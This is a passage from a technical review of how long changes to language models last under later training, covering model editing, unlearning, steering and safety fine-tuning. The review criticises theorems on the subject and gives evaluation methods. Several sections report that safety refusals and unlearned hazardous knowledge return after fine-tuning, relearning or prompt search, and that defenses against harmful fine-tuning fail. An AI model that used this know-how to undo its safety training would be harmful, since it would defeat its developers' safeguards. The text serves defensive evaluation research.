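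The other experiment tested *rebound*, the idea that a more deeply aligned model returns faster to its pretrained behavior. The team trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more first-round training started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. This surprising result doesn't follow from the theorem. In the spring analogy, more alignment data should make the alignment spring stiffer and the fall smaller. And because the second round directly taught the opposite behavior, the experiment can't show that unrelated training pulls a model back toward pretraining.

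Later evidence is mixed. The drift toward pretrained behavior that Bach and colleagues saw fits elasticity. But when Guo, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B more safety examples, its refusals held up somewhat better under harmless training. And when Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile edit faded, the model answered Intel, not Microsoft, so the original behavior doesn't always return when a change fades.

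Elasticity concerns the quantity of data, which is separate from all three meanings of precision. If the theorem held for real training, a broad change learned from a few examples would be fragile too, and training on 20 million tokens about one narrow fact would have an advantage in durability over a short course in general good conduct. The theory does not cover closed-form edits like ROME, which use almost no training data.

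### Overlapping concepts

A more recent theorem, from Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, deals directly with collateral damage when removing concepts from image generators. Someone who removes horses from a model wants even an indirect prompt such as "a jockey at the racetrack" to produce no horse, but still wants the model to produce pictures of donkeys. Wang and colleagues argue that robustly removing horses must also disturb the pictures of donkeys, because the model represents the two animals in overlapping regions of its activations.

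Their bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts, and ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. The damage γ is the average distance that removal moves the activations for other concepts. L is an upper limit on how much a concept's probability can change per unit of distance in activation space.

The team estimated κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If ε = 0.1 and L = 1, removing horses must move other concepts' activations by at least 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.73 on average, and removing castles must move them by at least 0.24. With the team's measured value of L, about 0.174, these minimums rise to 4.2 and 1.4. If instead L = 1 and γ is held to 0.1, some prompt must still produce the removed concept at least 88% of the time for horses and 63% for castles.

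In reversed form, the result is that a removal can't be robust if it hardly disturbs other concepts. This is closer than the other results to the conjecture that precise changes must be fragile. But it covers only robustness to indirect prompts, not to later training, and most of the conclusion comes from the assumptions.

One assumption is that robust removal must move each of the target's activations by some minimum distance Δ. This adds little, because the limit L already implies a minimum of (1 − ε)/L for any prompt that originally always produced the target. But that holds only if L applies across the original and edited models, which rules out methods that erase a concept only after the layer where the team measured activations. The team estimated L by changing prompts in the original model, so they did not test whether it applies across both models.

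The crucial step in the proof extends the minimum movement Δ from horses to neighboring concepts, applying it "by continuity" to every activation within a certain radius of the horse region. But continuity allows the movement to shrink smoothly from Δ at a horse to zero at a nearby donkey. A selective removal would do this, so the proof assumes the point in dispute.

The proof also assumes that at least a share κ of all prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap. But κ measures a share of the horse region, not of the prompts for other concepts. The team found seven neighbors of horse among the 64 other concepts in its vocabulary. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, that would be only 11% of the prompts for other concepts, far below the 81% the proof requires. A similar bound for neighbors alone would be more believable, and the experiments concentrate on neighbors.

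Wang and colleagues tested 13 removal methods on five concepts. None both suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct requests and preserved more than 80% of the neighbors, on average. The most aggressive method, STEREO, did more damage to neighbors where the estimated overlap was larger:

| Target | Overlap κ | Neighbors preserved by STEREO | Some of the neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% | fortress, palace, cathedral |
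| Cat | 0.77 | 28% | kitten, lynx, tiger |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% | mare, foal, donkey |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% | grizzly, panda, koala |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% | puppy, labrador, beagle |

The last column explains much of the pattern. A labrador is a dog, so a method that removes dogs should also remove labradors. All five neighbors of "dog" are kinds of dog, and mares alone cover 78% of the horse region, while donkeys cover 41%. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from asking a model to forget a category while keeping its members.

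STEREO destroyed two-thirds of castle's neighbors despite the low κ, so overlap isn't the only cause of damage. Overlap also had a weaker effect among five more targets, including snake, tree and car. As κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

How closely one direct test matches the formula depends on the layer where overlap is measured. STEREO moved the activations of horse's neighbors 3.1 times as far as those of castle's. At the layer where the team measured this movement, the overlaps were 0.61 and 0.39, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio was 3.0 at the different layer where they measured overlap.

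Overlap still matters, because if two concepts use the same computation, no edit to that computation can separate them. Superposition makes some sharing likely in language models too. The result limits how selective a thorough removal can be, but it gives no information about how quickly a selective one would fade.

### Unlearning without the training history

Developers often define ideal unlearning as *retrain equivalence*, which means behaving like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that local unlearning methods, a large class that uses only gradients computed on the forget set, can't guarantee this.

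The argument compares two models trained on the same datasets in different orders, A then B or B then A. They end with slightly different weights. A local method that doesn't know the order treats both in the same way, so it can bring both to the same target only if it removes the difference between them. In linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient ascent does the opposite. If X contains the k forget-set inputs and η is the step size, the difference after t steps is

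Δθₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔθ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX

The difference grows exponentially along any direction that the forget set uses. If M equals 0.1 along one such direction, for example, the difference grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Eventually, at most one of the two models can be close to the retrained one.

The theorem covers only linear regression and gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also makes each model's own error on the forget set grow without limit. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use a retain set, that prepare for unlearning during training, or that have formal guarantees under stronger assumptions. The theorem therefore does not cover RMU or gradient difference.

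The experiments extend the idea to language models and to NPO. The team fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on instructions, facts about fictional authors, math and refusals. They kept the first three in the same order, put the refusals in each of the four possible positions, and then used unlearning to remove the refusals. Retraining without the refusals would have the same target in every case, so a method that achieved retrain equivalence should have made the versions converge. Instead, the versions diverged within a few steps, and the effect on math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between some orders.

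Refusals were usually slowest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model learned them first and by 2.9 when it learned them last. Yu and colleagues report one exception to this recency effect among 15 combinations of model and method, but their table contains two. The effect is compatible with Deeb and Roger's finding that some methods remove fine-tuned facts more thoroughly than pretrained ones. The two studies measured different things, and a behavior that is slow to suppress can still be hard to recover afterward.

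In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on precision, the team taught Llama 3.2 3B a refusal and two wordings of a compliant answer to each of 40 unsafe prompts, using six different teaching orders. They then had the model unlearn one of the compliant wordings. The other wording remained likely in four of the orders but became less likely in the other two. The same method, applied to the same data, can therefore have a narrow or wide effect depending on the model's training history.

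Retrain equivalence is a demanding standard of precision because it specifies what the model should do on every input. The theorem limits how well a local method can meet that standard before any further training. A method that slightly misses the standard could still remove the knowledge permanently, and one that meets it exactly could leave knowledge that soon returns. For example, Lee and colleagues' bilingual model copied an English-only model almost perfectly, then quickly relearned Korean.

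### A limit of about 13 edits

Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, that superposition allows only about 13 single-fact edits to Llama 2 7B before they do too much damage to other facts.

Suppose a weight matrix W stores n facts as keys and values, with Wwᵢ = vᵢ, in a space of only d dimensions. If n is larger than d, the keys can't all be perpendicular. To change fact i without touching any other, an update ΔW would have to satisfy ΔWwᵢ = vᵢ′ − vᵢ and give zero for all the other keys. Once the other keys span the whole space, the only update that gives zero for all of them is no update at all. Guo bounds the average disturbance to another fact by

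(c/√d) · ‖vᵢ′ − vᵢ‖ · (1 − 1/α)

where α = n/d and c describes how far the keys are from perpendicular. For Llama 2 7B, the thesis uses d = 4,096, α = 2.1 and c = 1.10, so an edit disturbs each other fact by about 0.9% of its own size.

The limit on the number of edits is then

K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

where η is the typical size of an edit and τ is the total disturbance that the model can tolerate. With η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, this gives 12.8. The choice of τ matters a great deal, since values from 0.05 to 0.15 give limits from 6 to 19. Guo set it at the point where the model measurably begins to lose other facts, so a match with the observed limit for the same model is weak evidence.

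The formula also adds the disturbances as though they all pointed the same way, even though its derivation assumes that the edits are independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. With the same values, the total would then reach the tolerance after about 160 edits.

In the thesis's tests on Llama 2 7B, a model edited with ROME kept 91% of 5,000 unrelated facts after 10 edits, 84% after 15 and 58% after 50. The decline came at roughly the predicted point. MEMIT should have lasted about 38 edits because it used three layers. According to the text, its retention stayed above 90% until about 25 edits, but the table gives 84% at that point.

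The limit of 13 doesn't apply to editing in general. The thesis reports a limit of about 89 for edits of rank 10, and its formula gives higher limits for edits that span several layers. Cheng and colleagues put 1,000 facts into the same model with AlphaEdit and left most neighboring facts intact, and Yang, Tang and colleagues inserted 100,000 facts with ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods fit many facts together, so they can balance the facts against one another, while the limit of 13 applies to rank-one edits made one after another.

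The thesis describes the result as a conflict between *locality* and *generalization*, but "generalization" here means only that the edit works exactly for its own key, so the theorem doesn't cover paraphrases. It also counts every stored fact equally, whereas ROME and AlphaEdit are designed to push disturbances into directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The theorem does support the modest conclusion that a small footprint can't guarantee zero collateral damage in a crowded model. This damage comes from the edits themselves, not from later training that erases them.

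### What the proofs leave open

The five results constrain different things:

| Result | Disturbance it considers | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-power law | Later training | Behavior that depends on a few directions, if later gradients turn toward them |
| Elasticity | A small amount of later training | Behavior learned from little data, whatever its precision |
| Concept overlap | Indirect prompts | Selectivity of a thorough removal |
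| Retrain equivalence | None | Scope, for methods that see only the forget set |
| Limit on edits | More edits | Collateral damage from edits with a small footprint |

None of them proves that high selectivity implies low durability, and no theorem could prove it for every model, because simple counterexamples exist. In the two-weight example, the new task initially puts no pressure on s whatever the value of c, but the aligned behavior survives any amount of training on that task if c is zero and soon degrades if c is large. The earlier example of drifting keys shows the same thing.

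A proof of the conjecture would therefore also need the premise that, in real networks, selective changes couple more strongly to later tasks than unselective changes do. The closest evidence comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who compared narrow and general solutions but did not test the effect of unrelated later training.

Researchers could test the premise directly. Springer and colleagues consider the curvature this requires too computationally demanding, but the coupling depends only on the product (∇g)g, not the whole matrix. The difference between the gradients at two nearby points approximates this product well. The average squared overlap between the product and the gradients for a sample of the edited or aligned answers would then estimate γ², without the projection P. If precise changes are inherently fragile, this estimate should be higher for selective interventions than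 for diffuse ones with an equally strong effect.

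## How to compare interventions and judge whether a change will last

Nobody seems to have measured this coupling for a real intervention, so the only way to find out whether a change lasts is to disturb it and see what remains. Such tests can easily mislead. A change that did little can look durable, and a removal can look shallow because the test taught the model the answers again.

### A fair comparison, step by step

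A comparison should start with what the intervention is meant to change and who or what might undo it. A company that corrects a fact in its own hosted model mainly has to worry about its own next round of fine-tuning. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model on any data for as long as they like. For a company that steers its model to flatter less, unusual prompts and long conversations are a greater risk than further training. Evaluators should identify these risks before choosing a method, because they determine which tests matter.

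The next step is to pick a measure for each kind of precision that matters. Footprint is the easiest to measure, since anyone with both versions of a model can count the changed weights and layers and calculate the rank of each change. Scope needs two sets of prompts, which *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls positive probes, where the answer should change, and preservation probes, where it should not. If an editor makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should still name the US president correctly, but it should stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital, a kind of consequence that tests of isolated facts miss.

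Measuring selectivity requires looking inside the model, for example at how closely the update resembles the one for an unrelated text, as in CIR's comparison of Paris with Madrid. A general benchmark such as MMLU can't replace these measures. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) found that general scores were a poor guide to whether one intervention had impaired another.

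Then the researcher should tune every method to the same initial success and the same collateral damage. Careless tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Yang, Tang and colleagues took a fine-tuning editor that got 75.3% of 1,000 zsRE facts right in Llama 3 8B and changed only the order of training. Its success rose to 99.7%, and the model's general ability improved too. The change would have reversed a comparison with a rival method that scored 90%.

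If some methods can't reach the same success with the same damage, the researcher can run each at several strengths and compare the versions that do equal damage, or test only the facts that every method changed successfully. The later training has to match as well. Wen and Zhang stopped it when a model reached a set level on the new task, such as 95% accuracy at classifying movie reviews, so that no editing method would seem durable merely because its model had learned less afterward.

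Testing under one disturbance is not enough to compare interventions, because their rankings change from one disturbance to another, as ROME's did in Wen and Zhang's tests. Durability also depends on the subject of the new training data. Cheng and colleagues used MEMIT to put 100 zsRE facts into GPT-J, and 90% of them still worked after DoRA training on commonsense questions, but only 76% did after the same training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

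For open models, the list should include compression, since many people shrink a model before they run it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds translated prompts, because unlearning in one language doesn't always carry over to others.

Finally, evaluators should test each disturbance at several strengths and plot the results as curves. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept training models that had defenses against harmful fine-tuning, and all 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than it was at release. A single early measurement would have made many of those defenses look lasting. Repeating runs also helps, since results can vary with the random seed.

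### Controls and the errors they prevent

The simplest control is to test facts that nobody edited. If they fade along with the edited ones, the later training damaged the model in general, and the result is weak evidence about the edits. Wen and Zhang used this control to attribute the fading to editing. It also gives reason to doubt Cheng and colleagues' results for Llama 2 after full fine-tuning.

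For unlearning, the best control is a model trained without the forget set, because it shows how quickly a model learns the material for the first time. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports this comparison for a one-billion-weight model. A short round of retraining that included the forgotten material raised extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.742 in the model unlearned with RMU, but only from 0.064 to 0.071 in the model that had never seen the material. New learning therefore can't explain the rise after RMU.

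This control is hard to get for large modern models, where it matters most. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining one from scratch for each test is too expensive. Researchers therefore use small models, or they fine-tune a model on facts about invented people and train the control without those facts. But recently added facts are easier to remove, so the experiments with the best control tend to overstate how well the method works.

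Comparing against a model damaged by random noise helps avoid a different mistake, which is treating damage as durability. The damaged model may regain nothing during retraining because it can no longer do much of anything, or because the noise left the knowledge intact. If a measure of durability rates this model highly, as distance from the original weights does, then damage alone can produce a high score.

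Relearning tests also need held-out facts, excluded from the retraining data, to distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. These facts must be impossible to guess from the others, which is hard to arrange. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, checked a popular benchmark about 200 fictional authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

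*Distance Is Not Enough* used the same fictional authors, yet its never-taught model hardly improved. That paper measured how easily a model completes the exact text of an answer, so the multiple-choice format may have caused much of the problem. Deeb and Roger's randomly generated birthdays are a safer choice because a model can't infer one birthday from another.

The format of the answer can change which method performs better. Feng, Xu and colleagues retrained models that had been trained with RMU or NPO to unlearn hazardous biology. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level when they scored the letter that a model chose, but it recovered much less when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially after NPO. They also searched for short prompts that would draw out the right answer. When the model had to write the answer in words, the search succeeded less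 often after RMU than on the original model, but tended to succeed more often after NPO.

One recommendation is to test every method in several formats, including free writing. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows why. An editor called WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate side memory, succeeded on 81% of edits in a standard test with Llama 2 7B. But the model doesn't use the side memory when it generates text, so its written answers contained none of the edits.

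Prompts can add information too. Feng, Xu and colleagues looked at a test in which an automated search found a 100-token opening that restored accuracy to about 55% on nearly 1,300 four-choice questions. Those correct answers amount to about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and an opening of that length can hold about 1,500, so in principle it could have contained the answers. But the search had used fewer than ten of the questions, so it is unclear where the other answers would have come from. A more direct check would be to give the same opening to a model that was never taught the information.

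### A worked example

The final version of Cheng and colleagues' study gives success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, in percent:

| Editor | Before | After LoRA | Relative loss | After full fine-tuning | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 46 | 24.36 | 74 |
| MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 9 | 10.22 | 80 |

After LoRA, MEMIT had lost far less of its success, but AlphaEdit still scored about four points higher. A developer who wants the model to give as many correct answers as possible after other people adapt it should prefer AlphaEdit. A researcher who wants to know which kind of edit is more stable might pick MEMIT. If the developer can redo the edits after each update, the first column matters most, and AlphaEdit scores much higher there.

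The researcher's conclusion is the weakest of these, because the two editors started more than 40 points apart. It also ignores what Llama 2 knew already. Let s₀ and s₁ be an edited model's scores before and after the later training, and u₀ and u₁ the scores of an unedited model at the same two points. The share of the edit's own contribution that disappeared is

1 − (s₁ − u₁)/(s₀ − u₀)

In the larger test with 10,000 facts, unedited Llama 2 answered 45.6% of the questions correctly. If that figure also holds for these 1,000 facts and LoRA would not have changed it, AlphaEdit added about 48 points and kept 5, losing 90% of its gain. MEMIT added about 6 and kept 1, losing 84%. Under these assumptions, the large difference in decay nearly disappears, and the remainder depends on a fraction of a point in MEMIT's final score.

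Full fine-tuning reverses the ranking by relative loss, but it also damaged knowledge Llama 2 had before editing, so the reversal is weak evidence about the edits.

The two methods are better matched on GPT-J. With 1,000 zsRE edits, MEMIT started at 99.10% and AlphaEdit at 99.31%. After LoRA they were at 84.53% and 84.74%, which is no real difference. This result still calls for some caution, because the table also gives AlphaEdit exactly 84.74% after LoRA with 100 edits. The table also repeats the MEMIT figures for Llama 2 under both zsRE and COUNTERFACT. The preprint gives 100% and 94% for COUNTERFACT, so the copying error is probably in the COUNTERFACT figures and not in the zsRE figures used here.

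A better version of the experiment would use only facts that unedited Llama 2 gets wrong and that both editors changed successfully. The researcher would then count how many edits reverted after increasing amounts of LoRA training, and would give an unedited model the same training for comparison.

### Comparisons across families

Most studies compare methods within one family, but *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo et al., ICLR 2026) compares AlphaEdit with an unlearning method, ReLearn, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. The team arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, changed facts at the top, middle or bottom, and used between one and 10,000 training examples.

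AlphaEdit tended to change too much and ReLearn too little. Among the failures Luo and colleagues examined, 35% of AlphaEdit's and 15% of ReLearn's involved unwanted changes to related facts, while traces of the old fact remained in 20% of AlphaEdit's and 35% of ReLearn's. AlphaEdit raised accuracy on the changed subject to as much as 50% to 60% in economics, but did some damage to other subjects. ReLearn preserved other subjects better but gained at most 30%. Large training sets could also make a model inconsistent, so that it gave the new fact when asked in one direction and the old one when asked in reverse.

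The evidence about LoRA is more limited. With ten examples on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit reached 25% accuracy on the changed facts, while LoRA and ReLearn reached 16.7%. Guessing among four choices would also score 25%, though Luo and colleagues count the result in favor of editing. The study tests only one editor and one unlearning method, so it can't show that the differences hold for editing and unlearning in general. Its main experiments also don't train the models further after the change, so they measure scope and not durability.

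Kolbeinsson and colleagues come closer to a test of durability, since they apply one intervention after another. They tried 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The compression methods either prune weights or *quantize* them, which means storing each with fewer bits. One of the team's measures is *order sensitivity*,

∫ |κ(A then B) − κ(B then A)| dγ

where κ is a success score between 0 and 1 and γ is the strength of an intervention, such as the share of weights pruned. If edits work 80% of the time when pruning comes first and 50% when it comes last, for example, that level of pruning contributes 0.3.

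The order of editing and compression often mattered a great deal. Pruning a model after editing it by fine-tuning or LoRA destroyed the edits much faster than pruning it first. For quantization, editing first worked better with the GPTQ method, while quantizing first worked better with AWQ. An edit that passes its tests at release may therefore fail once someone compresses the model to run on a laptop.

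Their framework could treat unrelated fine-tuning as another intervention, but the study used fine-tuning only to insert facts and did not include steering. Newer benchmarks each cover part of the problem. *GONE* (2026) tests editing and unlearning together on 212 real entities and checks whether a model can recover a removed fact by reasoning from related ones. *TamperBench* (2026) covers model safety under fine-tuning and tampering.

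No benchmark seems to compare how well changes made by editing, unlearning, steering and ordinary fine-tuning survive the same later training. One obstacle is that no single target suits all four methods. Steering can't teach a model who the new president is, for example, and unlearning can't make it polite. A benchmark could still compare groups of methods on targets they share. Steering, weight editing and fine-tuning can all shorten answers, while editing, unlearning and document training can all displace an old fact. The later training should include both reinforcement learning and training on example answers, since their effects on the same edit can differ widely.

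### Choosing an intervention

The table gives a starting point for four common situations. It reflects my judgment of uneven evidence, because no study has compared the main options for any of these situations under the same disturbances.

| Situation | Who may disturb the change | Where to start | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stale fact | The developer, in later updates | A cheap edit, repeated after each update | Paraphrases, neighboring facts, consequences of the new fact, and prompts that mention the old answer |
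| A dangerous capability in an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | Leaving the material out of pretraining, or selective unlearning if the model is already trained | Relearning curves on held-out facts, compared with a model that never had the knowledge |
| A tone problem in a hosted model | Users, through their prompts | A system prompt, then steering if that is not enough | Long conversations, different kinds of writing, fluency and accuracy |
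| A core value | The developer, in later training | Varied training that explains the value, begun early and continued in later stages | Unfamiliar situations, including tasks with tools, after every stage of training |

The second row is the most demanding because the developer gets only one attempt. Selective unlearning has survived far less retraining than filtered pretraining, so a developer who can still choose between them should prefer filtering. The advice to train core values early is less certain, since early training has helped values last in some experiments but not in others.

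### Warning signs

Some signs that an edit is fragile are visible before anyone retrains the model. Cheng and colleagues compared 20 edits that survived fine-tuning with 20 that did not, and found that the lost edits had changed the model's activations less to begin with. An edit may also be fragile if its new answer is an uncommon word. It is also suspect if merely mentioning the old answer in the prompt brings that answer back.

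With unlearning, a developer can check which directions the update changed. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining reverses changes in the strongest directions first, so an update concentrated there will probably not last. It is also a bad sign if forgetting begins only after the loss on the retain set starts to rise. For refusals, the developer can check whether the model still declines once its answer has begun to comply. If a value holds in chat but fails when the model uses tools, the model probably learned something narrower than the developer intended.

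None of these signs has a known error rate, and several come from a single study. They can help rule out a weak candidate with little effort, but a developer who needs a durable change should still retrain a copy of the model and measure how much of the change remains.

### When to reapply an edit

A change doesn't have to be durable if the developer who made it also controls the later training. They can repeat a precise edit after each update, which restores its full effect and avoids the broader side effects of document training. Cheng and colleagues warn that re-editing after every adaptation may take a lot of computing time, but the amount depends on the editor. Luo and colleagues needed about six hours on an H100 chip for 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. At its reported speed, the fine-tuning editor LocFT-BF would need under 17 minutes for the same number on a model with seven or eight billion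 weights.

The developer should keep an unedited copy of the model and a complete list of the edits, fine-tune the unedited copy, and then apply the whole list. This avoids the harm that edits can do to later training and keeps new edits from being added to a model that still carries traces of old ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest collecting new facts into small batches if a delay is acceptable. If the developer also compresses the model, it is worth trying compression both before and after editing.

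Each round needs its own check for collateral damage, because the updated model may store neighboring facts differently. The editing method may also fail when the developer moves to a new base model, as MEMIT did on Cheng and colleagues' distilled DeepSeek model.
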